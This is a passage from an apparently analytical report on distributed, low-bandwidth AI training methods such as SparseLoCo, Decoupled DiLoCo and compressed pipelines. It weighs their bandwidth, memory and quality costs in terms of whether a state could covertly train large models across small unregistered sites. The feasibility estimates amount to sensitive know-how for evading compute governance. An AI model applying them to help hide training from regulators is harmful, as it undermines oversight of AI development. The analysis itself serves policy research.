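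On a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, DeMo reached a loss of 2.63 with k = 32 and 2.71 with k = 2, compared with 2.73 for AdamW. Each chip sent 110 MB per step with k = 32 and 6.9 MB with k = 2, compared with 2,417 MB for AdamW. But AdamW ran with default settings. In a later version of the paper, Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly on a 300-million-parameter model, and DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of steps. The original DisTrO comparison had also used a single, untuned setting. The published work therefore supports a large cut in traffic with a modest loss of quality, rather than the improvement suggested by the early loss figures.

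### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, sends rarely and sends little. The replicas compute their pseudo-gradients Δₘ as in DiLoCo. Then three updates follow, in which eₘ is replica m's stored remainder, sₘ is what it sends, Top-k keeps the largest entries and Q rounds them to two bits:

sₘ = Q(Top-k(βeₘ + Δₘ))

eₘ ← βeₘ + Δₘ − sₘ

θ ← θ − η(s₁ + … + s_M)/M

The last line omits DiLoCo's outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues first tried keeping the momentum and sending fewer entries, but the loss rose steeply, with or without error feedback. They suspect that the momentum kept moving the model along the few large entries that were sent, at the expense of everything else.

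The remainder can replace the momentum because it is updated in nearly the same way, as a decaying sum of past pseudo-gradients. If each replica kept its own momentum and the replicas averaged the results, the outcome would be identical to DiLoCo's. In SparseLoCo, each replica also removes the largest entries from its sum, which appears to do little harm. On the 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo's loss was 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. The loss was 2.761 when each replica kept its own momentum and removed the largest 25% of entries after every round.

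This also explains why sending more data can make the model worse. If a replica sends almost everything, the remainder is nearly empty, and SparseLoCo turns into plain averaging without momentum. With eight replicas and H = 15, the loss was 2.79 when the replicas sent 0.78% of the entries, 2.70 at 3.12% and 2.77 at 25%.

The next table compares the methods on that model, trained on 10 billion tokens. Traffic is the message size Sarfi and colleagues give, multiplied by the number of exchanges.

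| Method | Exchanges | Entries sent | Sent per replica over the run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW | 2,445 | 100% | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 163 | 100% | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 2,445 | 0.78% | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 163 | 3.12% | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 163 | 0.78% | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

Researchers disagree on whether DeMo or DiLoCo trains better. Peng and colleagues found a lower perplexity for DeMo when both methods downloaded the same amount of data, in a test with eight replicas and 300 million parameters. Each group found that its own method performed best, which is common when researchers also tune the rival methods. DeMo has a further drawback for distant sites because it exchanges data at every step and incurs the network delay each time.

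### Where the factor of 146 comes from

The largest model trained with SparseLoCo is Covenant-72B, which volunteers with rented or owned chips trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, put the compression at more than 146-fold. The figure follows from the settings. Each replica cuts its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers (64 × 64) and keeps the 64 largest in each block, or one in 64. A kept number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 2¹² = 4,096. The saving against 32-bit values is therefore

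(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 32 × 64 / 14 ≈ 146.

For 72 billion parameters, this comes to 1.125 billion kept numbers of 14 bits each, or about 2 GB per replica per round instead of 288 GB. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a 32-bit gradient at every step. DiLoCo with 4-bit values and the same interval would upload 18 times as much.

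Positions take up six-sevenths of the message, and they can be encoded in fewer bits. The shortest possible code for 64 positions out of 4,096 needs about 7.4 bits per position, which would raise the compression to nearly 220-fold. Sarfi and colleagues wrote a coder that comes close to this limit and called its overhead negligible, but Lidin and colleagues found the overhead of such a scheme significant and stayed with 12 bits per position.

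### Downloads grow with the number of sites

Compressed updates are hard to sum as they pass between replicas. In a ring all-reduce, the message normally stays the same size. But when replicas send only their largest entries, they mostly choose different positions, so the message grows as their updates are added. Covenant-72B instead used an all-gather, in which each replica uploaded its 2 GB update once to a cloud storage service and then downloaded the updates of all the others.

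Each of the M replicas downloads updates from the other M − 1. The table compares the download per round for a 72-billion-parameter model, assuming one replica per site, with that for an all-reduce of complete pseudo-gradients in 4-bit values.

| Sites | SparseLoCo, all-gather | Time at 1 Gbps | 4-bit DiLoCo, all-reduce | Time at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 36 GB | 5 minutes |
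| 8 | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 63 GB | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 37 GB | 5 minutes | 68 GB | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 195 GB | 26 minutes | 71 GB | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,967 GB | 4.4 hours | 72 GB | 10 minutes |

Beyond about 37 sites, the method that compresses more has the larger downloads. In general, the two methods' downloads are the same size when the number of sites is twice the extra compression, which here is 2 × 18.3. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for DeMo. With eight replicas and k = 32, it sends 128 times fewer numbers than data-parallel training but receives only 16 times fewer. They recommend DeMo for a small number of data centres, each of which trains internally in the standard way and counts as one large replica. A central server could also add up the updates and return only the sum, which cannot have more entries than the model has parameters, but the server would have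 to handle the whole network's traffic.

The speeds given for Covenant-72B do not fit this arithmetic. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with up to 20 replicas on connections of at most 500 "Mb/s" down and 110 up. At 500 megabits per second, downloading 37 GB would take about ten minutes, and utilisation would be about 67% instead of the 94.5% they calculate. The figures agree if the unit is megabytes, which would mean download speeds of up to 4 Gbps. That is a fast business connection, which a small hidden site on an ordinary line could not count on.

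### What compression costs in quality

Compression itself seems to raise the loss only slightly. In the largest controlled test of SparseLoCo, with 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50, the loss was 2.36 when sending 6.25% of the entries, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data-parallel training. On a small mixture-of-experts model with 645 million parameters in total, the loss was within 0.002 of that for data-parallel training. Adding replicas raises the loss more. On the 512-million-parameter model with H = 50, going from eight replicas to 32 raised SparseLoCo's best loss from 2.78 to 2.88 and DiLoCo's from 2.81 to 2.93, while data-parallel training stayed at 2.69.

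However, it is hard to combine large savings from compression with large savings from long intervals between synchronisations. The following results are for the 512-million-parameter model. The run with H = 250 was trained on twice as much text as the others.

| H | Best share of entries to send | Share per inner step | Best SparseLoCo loss | DiLoCo loss | SparseLoCo loss at 1.56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
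| 15 | 3.12% | 0.21% | 2.70 | 2.76 | 2.74 |
| 50 | 12.5% | 0.25% | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.89 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.25% | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.02 |
| 250 | 50% | 0.20% | 2.73 | 2.77 | 3.00 |

After a longer interval, a pseudo-gradient contains more information, so the replicas have to send more of it. At the best settings, they sent entries for 0.2% to 0.25% of the parameters per inner step, however long the interval was, so synchronising less often saved hardly any traffic. Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of the entries with H = 30. On the small model, sending that share gave a lower loss than DiLoCo at H = 15 but a higher one at H = 50, so it is unclear whether the 146-fold compression and the claimed improvement over DiLoCo's loss apply to the same setting. Larger models may tolerate more compression, but nobody has run the comparison.

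Other combinations have been tested only at small scale. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, 2025) applied DeMo's transform to DiLoCo's outer momentum, with H = 128 and a three-layer language model. With two replicas, traffic fell 14-fold compared with DiLoCo, and perplexity rose from 35.35 to 35.48. With four, traffic fell only about 8-fold, consistent with downloads growing as replicas are added, and perplexity rose from 33.33 to 35.48.

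*Lordo* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) adapts low-rank training to long intervals between synchronisations. If each replica chooses its own r directions from small batches, the choice is noisy and the replicas' updates interfere. If all replicas take their directions from the averaged pseudo-gradient, training never leaves the first set, because that average lies within the directions already in use. The paper's method, LoRDO, uses shared directions but adds a little of the full gradient to every inner step, so that training can move in new directions. In models with 125 million and 720 million parameters, its perplexity was within 1% of that of low-rank data-parallel training, with about a tenth of the communication. The saving comes from the long intervals and from compressing Adam's running averages, which DiLoCo does not exchange at all. LoRDO still sends the pseudo-gradient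 at full size, so compared with DiLoCo it would save memory at each site but no traffic between sites.

Epoch AI judges that these techniques reduce quality only modestly, but notes that many are untested at scale or in combination. CocktailSGD, which combines quantisation with sparsification, has worked on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning, which changes a model far less than training from scratch does. There is no controlled evidence at 72 billion parameters, because Sarfi and colleagues considered a matching single-site run too expensive.

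## Models too large for a single site

All the methods described so far put at least one complete replica at each site. A site's memory therefore limits the model's size, and adding sites does not raise that limit.

### How large a model one site can hold

Training with 16-bit arithmetic usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight that the optimiser updates, and eight for Adam's two running averages. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow at an unregistered site, have 1,280 GB of memory in total, enough for 80 billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the limit for the same site at 91 billion, assuming 8-bit arithmetic. That is about 14 bytes per parameter, which is consistent with cutting the weight and gradient to one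 byte each and leaving the rest unchanged. Neither figure includes memory for intermediate results. DiLoCo's two extra numbers per parameter would add eight bytes if they were stored in the chips' memory at 32 bits each, which would reduce the 80 billion to 53 billion.

However, only the 16-bit weights and gradients have to be on the chips. If the other 12 bytes per parameter sit in the servers' ordinary memory, the same 16 chips could hold up to 320 billion parameters, again before counting intermediate results. The servers would need 3.8 terabytes of ordinary memory, and each update would take longer. But 16 H100s would need about 20 minutes to process a batch of 4 million tokens with a model that large, so the slower update would add relatively little time. Fifty A100s, an older Nvidia chip, have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but 4,000 GB of memory, enough for 250 billion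 parameters at 16 bytes each. Rahman therefore wants registration rules to count memory as well.

### Small models trained on too much text

A model of 91 billion parameters is Chinchilla-optimal at about 10^24 FLOP. Beyond that point, adding sites adds compute but doesn't allow a larger model, so all the extra compute goes into training on more text. At 10^25 FLOP the model trains on ten times the optimal number of tokens for its size, and at 10^26 on a hundred times. In the loss formula that Hoffmann's group fitted, more text shrinks the text term, but the model-size term stays at 406.4/N^0.34, which is 0.076 for this model.

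Rahman expresses the loss of quality as wasted compute by estimating how much compute an optimally sized model would need to match the small model. The last column of the table, the product of the first two, gives the result relative to the compute at which the small model would have been optimal.

| Text, relative to the optimum | Share of compute that counts | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
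| 1.3 times | 98% | 1.3 times |
| 7 times | 63% | 4.4 times |
| 15 times | 45% | 6.8 times |
| 21 times | 37% | 7.7 times |
| 51 times | 21% | 10.8 times |

Going from 7 times the optimum to 51 times takes seven times the compute but is worth only 2.5 times as much. Rahman thinks the adjustment is too pessimistic at modest ratios, because developers often overtrain on purpose.

The supply of text could be a harder limit. The 180-billion-parameter model in the last row, trained on 51 times the optimal amount of text, would need about 180 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Rahman assumes that an evader has enough text without repeating any, and puts the requirement at "tens of trillions" of tokens, which seems too low for that row. A model learns less from text each time it is repeated, and the table doesn't account for this.

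### Spreading the layers over several sites

Pipeline parallelism avoids the memory limit by splitting one replica across several sites. Each site holds a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first site runs its layers on a few sequences of text (a microbatch) and sends the results, called activations, to the second site, which runs its own layers on them and sends its results onward. The activations consist of d numbers per token, where d is the width of the model. The last site computes the loss. Gradients with respect to the activations, which have the same size as the activations, then travel back from site to site. The gradients for the weights stay at the site that holds those weights, unless there are several replicas to average.

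With DiLoCo, sites can train for a hundred steps before sending anything, but a pipeline has to send data during every step, because the second site has nothing to work on until the first site's activations arrive. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that Pluralis Research trained over the internet. At the model's width of 5,120, the activations for one sequence of 4,096 tokens take up 671 megabits in 32-bit numbers. Sending them over a 200 Mbps link would take 3.4 seconds, while a typical contributor's chip needed about 0.28 seconds to process a microbatch. Each training step used 2,048 sequences, and without compression, 344 GB would have crossed each boundary between stages at every step, ten times the size of the whole model's gradient.

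Pipelines also leave chips idle when the network is fast. With six stages and a single microbatch, only one site works at a time. Cutting the batch into m microbatches lets the sites work on different ones at once, but the last site still has to wait for the first microbatch to reach it, and the first site runs out of new text before the others finish. With p equal stages, these gaps take up a share

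(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

of the time, which is 20% for six stages and 20 microbatches and about 5% for 100 microbatches. A slow link adds further gaps throughout the step, whenever a site finishes one microbatch before the next has arrived.

### The square-cube argument

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues pointed out in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) that these gaps shrink as models get wider. For each token, the arithmetic in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, d, but the layer passes on only d numbers. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic. They call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations and produces n² numbers.

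One test used 12 servers connected at 500 Mbps, each running one layer of a model on a single V100 (an Nvidia chip from 2017). The chips were busy 32% of the time with a model width of 4,096, and 82% of the time with GPT-3's width of 12,288. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds cut these figures to 15% and 60%, so latency, which hardly affects DiLoCo, noticeably slows a pipeline.

But the argument assumes that a site's share of the model grows with the width. Each server in the test held one layer, and a layer three times as wide has nine times as many parameters. A small site whose memory is already full can't take on larger layers, so it has to hold fewer of them. If it holds P parameters, it does about 6P operations per token and sends 2d numbers, one set forward and one back. At a working speed of F operations per second and b bits per number, it needs an upload speed of

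dbF / 3P.

With P fixed, a wider model needs a faster link, which is the reverse of the square-cube law.

The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and a width of 16,384, would need six of the 1,280 GB sites at 16 bytes per parameter. If the H100s run at 40% of their top speed and send 16-bit numbers, each middle site would have to upload about 8.3 Gbps continuously and download at the same rate. That upload rate is nearly 140 times that of a typical home connection.

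Ryabinin and colleagues also trained a language model on 400 cheap cloud chips for about four weeks, with activations in 8 bits, and its loss fell much as in ordinary data-parallel training. To reduce traffic, all 16 layers in a stage shared the same weights, so the model had only 1 billion parameters, although it took as much arithmetic as one with 13 billion. In a speed test with ordinary layers, the cheap chips processed 46% as much text as they would have with a perfect network. The figure for the faster A100s was only 32%, because a faster chip finishes its work sooner and spends a larger share of its time waiting for the network.

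### Placing experts at different sites

Memory is an even tighter limit for a mixture of experts. In such a model, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, but all the parameters have to be stored. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would fill more than eight of the 1,280 GB sites. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) proposed placing the experts on different volunteers' computers. Epoch AI mentions a more recent protocol, SPES, that also splits experts between machines.

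If each token's activations travel to the chosen experts, they have to go out and come back at every layer that has experts. In a model with 60 such layers that picks two experts per token at each layer, all at other sites, each token's activations would make 240 trips between sites in the forward pass, compared with five in a pipeline of six sites. Ryabinin and colleagues note that the 2020 method needs at least 1 Gbps. Avraham and colleagues point out that even inside a data centre, DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could visit because its chips had slower links than usual. Splitting experts across sites therefore looks less suitable for slow links than splitting layers.

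### Protocol Models

Pluralis's method for compressing activations, Protocol Models, relies on how a transformer (the standard design for language models) builds them up. Each token starts as a list of d numbers, its embedding, and every layer adds something to that list. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the layers may add. If every layer can add only multiples of two fixed lists, u₁ and u₂, the total that any number of layers add has the form au₁ + bu₂. A site that knows u₁ and u₂ needs only the numbers a and b to rebuild that total.

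The experiments used 40 lists for a model with a width of 4,096, so a site sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, about a hundred times fewer. The sender first subtracts a fixed part of the token's embedding, and the receiver looks up that part in its own copy of the embedding table and adds it back. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form. The lists stay fixed for 500 steps at a time and can change slightly between those periods.

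Ramasinghe and colleagues tested compressed communication by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They spread its 32 layers over 64 of Nvidia's low-end L4 chips in North America, Europe and Asia, with neighbouring stages always in different regions and links of 60 to 350 Mbps. Training ran as fast as on the same number of chips in one region with links of at least 16 Gbps, but was 13 times slower without compression.

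Pluralis-8B used a revised version of the method in a much longer run, with seven stages and 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. For the same theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own data-centre machines, which were busy 81% to 87% of the time. The middle stages ran mostly on volunteers' machines. Machines in those stages were busy 42% to 50% of the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case volunteers left.

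Hundredfold compression would cut the bandwidth needed by each of the six sites holding the 405-billion-parameter Llama from 8.3 Gbps to about 83 Mbps, which many ordinary business lines can provide.

### What compressed activations cost

Ramasinghe and colleagues call their compression lossless, and the receiving site recovers exactly what the sender computed. But the method restricts the model itself, which might then learn less. They found no such effect when they trained a model with 640 million parameters on 12 billion tokens. It reached a perplexity of 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without.

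*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) reports a very different result from its own test of the method. With 1 billion parameters, four stages and only eightfold compression, the loss was 3.05, against 2.68 without compression. An uncompressed model half the size reached 2.84 with a quarter of the compute, so the compute penalty in this test was more than fourfold. Janson and colleagues were promoting a rival method, in which each boundary between stages learns its own set of directions. That method reached a loss of 2.72. Their main tests also used Muon, whereas Ramasinghe and colleagues had adapted AdamW, an older optimiser.

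The Pluralis-8B run does not settle the disagreement. Its loss stayed close to that of a reference run on a single cluster, but the reference run used the same compression and covered less than half as many steps. The comparison therefore measures the effect on loss of unreliable machines and links, but not of compression.

Methods that only approximate the activations also let errors build up from one pipeline stage to the next. When replicas compress their gradients, the errors partly cancel in the average, and error feedback sends the missing part later. In a pipeline, the next stage computes directly with the distorted activations and passes the distortion on, and by the time a correction could arrive, the sites are working on other text. If each stage increases the incoming error by half and adds a new error as large as the first, the error after seven boundaries is about 32 times the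 error after one. Ramasinghe and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially with depth when weights and activations are large enough. In their tests at hundredfold compression, keeping only the largest entries or using an ordinary low-rank approximation stopped the model from learning properly.

It is unclear how fast the damage grows in practice as stages are added. Rahman conservatively estimates that compressing activations over eight stages leaves 56% of the compute effective, which means losing about 8% at each boundary between stages. When Janson and colleagues went from four stages to eight, the model's loss rose only from 2.72 to 2.73 with their own method and from 3.05 to 3.08 with Pluralis's. Differences that small may be due to chance, since the compressed model did better than the uncompressed one in one of their tests of 500-million-parameter models.

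They tested nothing above 1 billion parameters. Pluralis-8B is larger, but at 16 bytes per parameter it would take up only about a ninth of the memory of a site with 16 H100s, so such a site would not need a pipeline to train it. A state would need a pipeline for models of hundreds of billions of parameters, and no one has measured the loss of quality from compressed activations or the idle time over slow links at that size.

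## Training without waiting for every site

Pipelines and plain DiLoCo both need every site to be working. In DiLoCo, the outer step cannot start until the slowest replica has finished its inner steps and sent its pseudo-gradient, so one slow or broken site leaves all the others idle. The risk grows with the number of sites. If each of 100 sites is independently offline 1% of the time, all 100 are online at once only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

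Chips also break. If each one fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, while a hundred sites with 16 chips each together have one every 5.5 hours. If every failure stopped all the work for ten minutes, the hundred sites would lose about 3% of their time. Broken chips are therefore mainly a problem for the largest companies. Scattered small sites are more likely to lose time to unreliable connections and to chips that run at different speeds.

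### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo from Google in which groups of chips, called learners, never wait for one another. Each learner trains its own replica of the model in the standard way, so a failure inside a learner still interrupts that learner. The learners exchange weights through a synchroniser, a program on ordinary processors that keeps the shared weights and the outer momentum.

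As in Streaming DiLoCo, the model is sent in fragments. The tests used 24 fragments and H = 24, so one fragment was due at each step. Each fragment goes through the following cycle.

1. **Train.** The learners take inner steps. After each step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. **Reach a quorum.** When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until at least K learners have reported. Most tests used K = 1.
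3. **Allow a grace window.** If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits slightly longer so that more learners can take part.
4. **Collect and weight.** It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and gives each copy a weight.
5. **Take the outer step.** It computes the weighted average of the pseudo-gradients and updates the shared fragment with Nesterov momentum.
6. **Send back.** Every connected learner receives the new fragment, overwrites its own copy and continues training.

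The grace window adds no delay because the learners keep computing throughout. Each exchange may take up to two inner steps. With 5-second steps, a quorum that arrives after 1 second and a transfer that takes 3, the window can last at most 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 seconds. In the tests, it lasted at most one step.

A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose learner A has taken 24 steps of a million tokens each. Learner B uses the same batch size but runs at half the speed, so it has taken 12 steps and its weight is half of A's. Learner C has lost half its chips and has taken 24 steps of half a million tokens each. It has processed as many tokens as B, but its weight is a quarter of A's because its smaller batches gave noisier gradients.

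Averaging the pseudo-gradients of many learners also makes the update too short. The pseudo-gradients are almost perpendicular to one another, so the average of M of them is shorter than each one by a factor of about √M, or four for 16 learners. For most of the model, the synchroniser therefore averages their lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

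After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly old weights, and the next fragments bring it up to date. After a long one, it needs a fresh copy of the model. The learner connects to the synchroniser, waits for the first update and notes its time stamp. It then requests the weights and Adam's running averages from a healthy learner. The healthy learner sends them once it has received the same update, and keeps training during the transfer. The returning learner stores any updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards. The other learners have to wait only if the transfer takes longer than 24 steps.

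### What Google simulated and what it trained

Google's million-chip cluster was simulated. A simulator generated a schedule of chip failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year and that regrouping the remaining chips takes tens of seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues then trained real models on roughly a thousand chips, making learners drop out and return according to that schedule. The benchmark scores therefore come from real models, but the figures for useful time are simulated.

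Useful time, or "goodput", is the share of the cluster's total chip time that goes into useful training steps.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data-parallel | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

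Elastic data-parallel training drops the group of chips containing the failure and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster pauses while it regroups. With eight learners, only an eighth of the cluster pauses. Eight learners on 1.2 million chips therefore achieve the same 88% as a single elastic cluster of 150,000. Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88% with 27% for data-parallel training without elasticity, but the elastic version's 58% is the fairer comparison.

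In their main quality test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, while elastic data-parallel training averaged 69.7 and 59.4. They also compared the methods without failures at three model sizes, using less text.

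| Parameters | Tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: data-parallel | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are about equal, and the image scores are slightly lower at every size. But benchmarks are imprecise. When Google gave the 5-billion-parameter models identical further training, the one from Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher than the data-parallel one on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Differences like these could easily hide a compute penalty of 10% or 20%.

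Adding learners reduces downtime but can also lower quality. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained without failures, going from eight learners to 16 left the text score unchanged but lowered the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. Google tested at most 16 learners, and a programme with 16 chips per site might need far more sites than that.

Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions. Over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, training ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre.

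### Mixed chips and part-time sites

A state that collects chips covertly may have to accept whatever chip models it can get. Google tested training on mixed hardware by running four learners on one generation of its TPU chips and four on another. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added a further 10% of artificial variation in speed.

When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, useful time fell to 84%. With K = 1 and no grace window, no learner had to wait, but the synchroniser usually merged the work of only one learner at a time. The average image score dropped from 37.6 to 25.7, and the text score from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the grace window kept useful time at 100% and raised the scores to 37.0 and 55.3. Model quality therefore depends on most learners taking part in most exchanges.

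This test provides little evidence about chips that differ in speed by a factor of three, as an A100 and an H100 do. A planner could even out such differences by giving sites with older chips more of them, as Google did to compensate for differences in memory.

Sites can also join for part of a run. Google kept four learners running throughout and sometimes added up to 12 more, as if spare chips became available at night. The enlarged group did half of the run's work at four times the normal speed, so the ideal duration was 62.5% of the original (0.5 + 0.5/4). Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% of the original time, and data-parallel training with the same extra chips took 80%. Scores hardly changed.

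### Averaging in pairs

Decoupled DiLoCo still relies on a synchroniser that every learner can reach. Gossip methods work without one because each replica averages with only one or a few others at a time.

Suppose four replicas have the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 for some weight, so the overall average is 6. Averaging the first two together and the last two together gives 2, 2, 10 and 10. Pairing the replicas differently in the next round brings all four to 6. With random pairs among M replicas, each round multiplies the squared distance from the overall average by (M − 2)/(2(M − 1)) on average, which is a third for four replicas and almost a half for a thousand. Each replica sends one copy of its update per round, however many replicas there are, and a broken link affects only one pair. However, the replicas never agree exactly, because they drift apart again during the inner steps.

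*NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues at Gensyn, 2025) applied this idea to DiLoCo. After its inner steps, a replica averages its pseudo-gradient with that of a random partner and moves its weights towards the partner's. On 32 chips with 100 Mbps links, a step took 15 seconds on average, compared with 62 for DiLoCo. A model with 6.8 billion parameters, trained on 16 replicas, reached a perplexity of 16.6 with NoLoCo, 17.3 with DiLoCo and 15.7 with data-parallel training. But the speed test used the same interval between exchanges for both methods, whereas in the quality tests NoLoCo exchanged data every 50 steps and DiLoCo every 100. At those settings, NoLoCo's fourfold speed advantage would shrink to about twofold.

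*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison from the rival company Pluralis Research, found that pairing lowers quality. It tested a close relative of NoLoCo and Pluralis's own method, which divides the exchange in two. In the first part, all replicas average their weights in the background. Each replica starts the next round from its own latest weights without waiting for the result, and later applies its new pseudo-gradient to the average. In the second part, which is optional, the replicas pause and average their pseudo-gradients in pairs. The table gives perplexities for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 10 billion tokens, with H = 100. The utilisation figures are simulated and apply to eight replicas.

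| Method | Perplexity, 8 replicas | Perplexity, 16 replicas | Utilisation at 100 Mbps | Utilisation at 200 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 17.53 | 17.22 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 18.65 | 19.99 | 36% | 53% |
| Pairs only | 19.37 | 22.24 | 49% | 66% |
| Background averaging | 19.42 | 21.39 | 56% | 100% |
| Background averaging and pairs | 18.80 | 20.70 | 36% | 66% |

Averaging in the background almost doubles DiLoCo's speed at 200 Mbps, so training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks instead of 29. But the model learns less from each token, although with eight replicas the gap narrowed from 0.77 to 0.39 after 30 billion tokens. With 16 replicas, every alternative to DiLoCo fell further behind it, and pairing alone did worst. Gossip's loss of quality has so far grown with the number of replicas, although in theory it should suit very large numbers of sites because the traffic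 per site stays constant.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

All these methods are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and learns from its scores. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

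The work can be split between generators, which write the attempts, and trainers, which compute gradients and update the weights. Generators exchange nothing with each other. They need new weights from time to time, and they send back text, which takes up little space. A batch of 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, totals about 164 MB across all generators.

Generators also need much less memory than trainers because they store only the 16-bit weights, which take up two bytes per parameter instead of the 16 bytes needed for training. A site with 16 H100s could train only an 80-billion-parameter model in the usual way, but it could generate text with a model of up to 640 billion parameters, before counting the memory for attempts in progress.

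RL also tolerates delay better than pretraining. In pretraining, an update that arrives late contains gradients for weights that have since changed. In RL, the generators send text, and the trainers compute a fresh gradient from it with the current weights. A correct solution is still correct if it came from a slightly older version of the model, so the generators can keep working with old weights until the new ones arrive.

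### INTELLECT-2

In 2025, Prime Intellect tested this arrangement by further training QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). A single trusted cluster updated the weights, while volunteers around the world ran the machines that generated attempts, more than 800 of them according to Epoch AI.

In each round, the generators wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, and the trainers took eight optimiser steps on the results. Relay servers then sent the new weights, a 62 GB file, to the generators. The broadcast took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. In the main run, collecting and checking enough attempts took another 29 minutes, so a usable batch was ready 43 minutes after the broadcast began. The trainers needed 21 minutes per round. They avoided long waits by using attempts from weights that were two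 rounds old, which allowed about 42 minutes for the broadcast and the new attempts. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds had not slowed learning.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about four times as much compute as training, even though generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. One reason is that a generator reads the model's weights from memory for every new token, so its chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Another is that the run discarded groups of attempts with identical scores and generated more to replace them. If the ratio counted actual operations, the generators would have produced at least a dozen tokens for every token used in training, so it more likely reflects the capacity of the chips in use.

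The training improved QwQ-32B only slightly. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. The model had already gone through extensive RL, which left little room for improvement. The run is good evidence that generation works over ordinary internet links, but weak evidence about how much a model can gain from training this way.

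### Sending only the weights that changed

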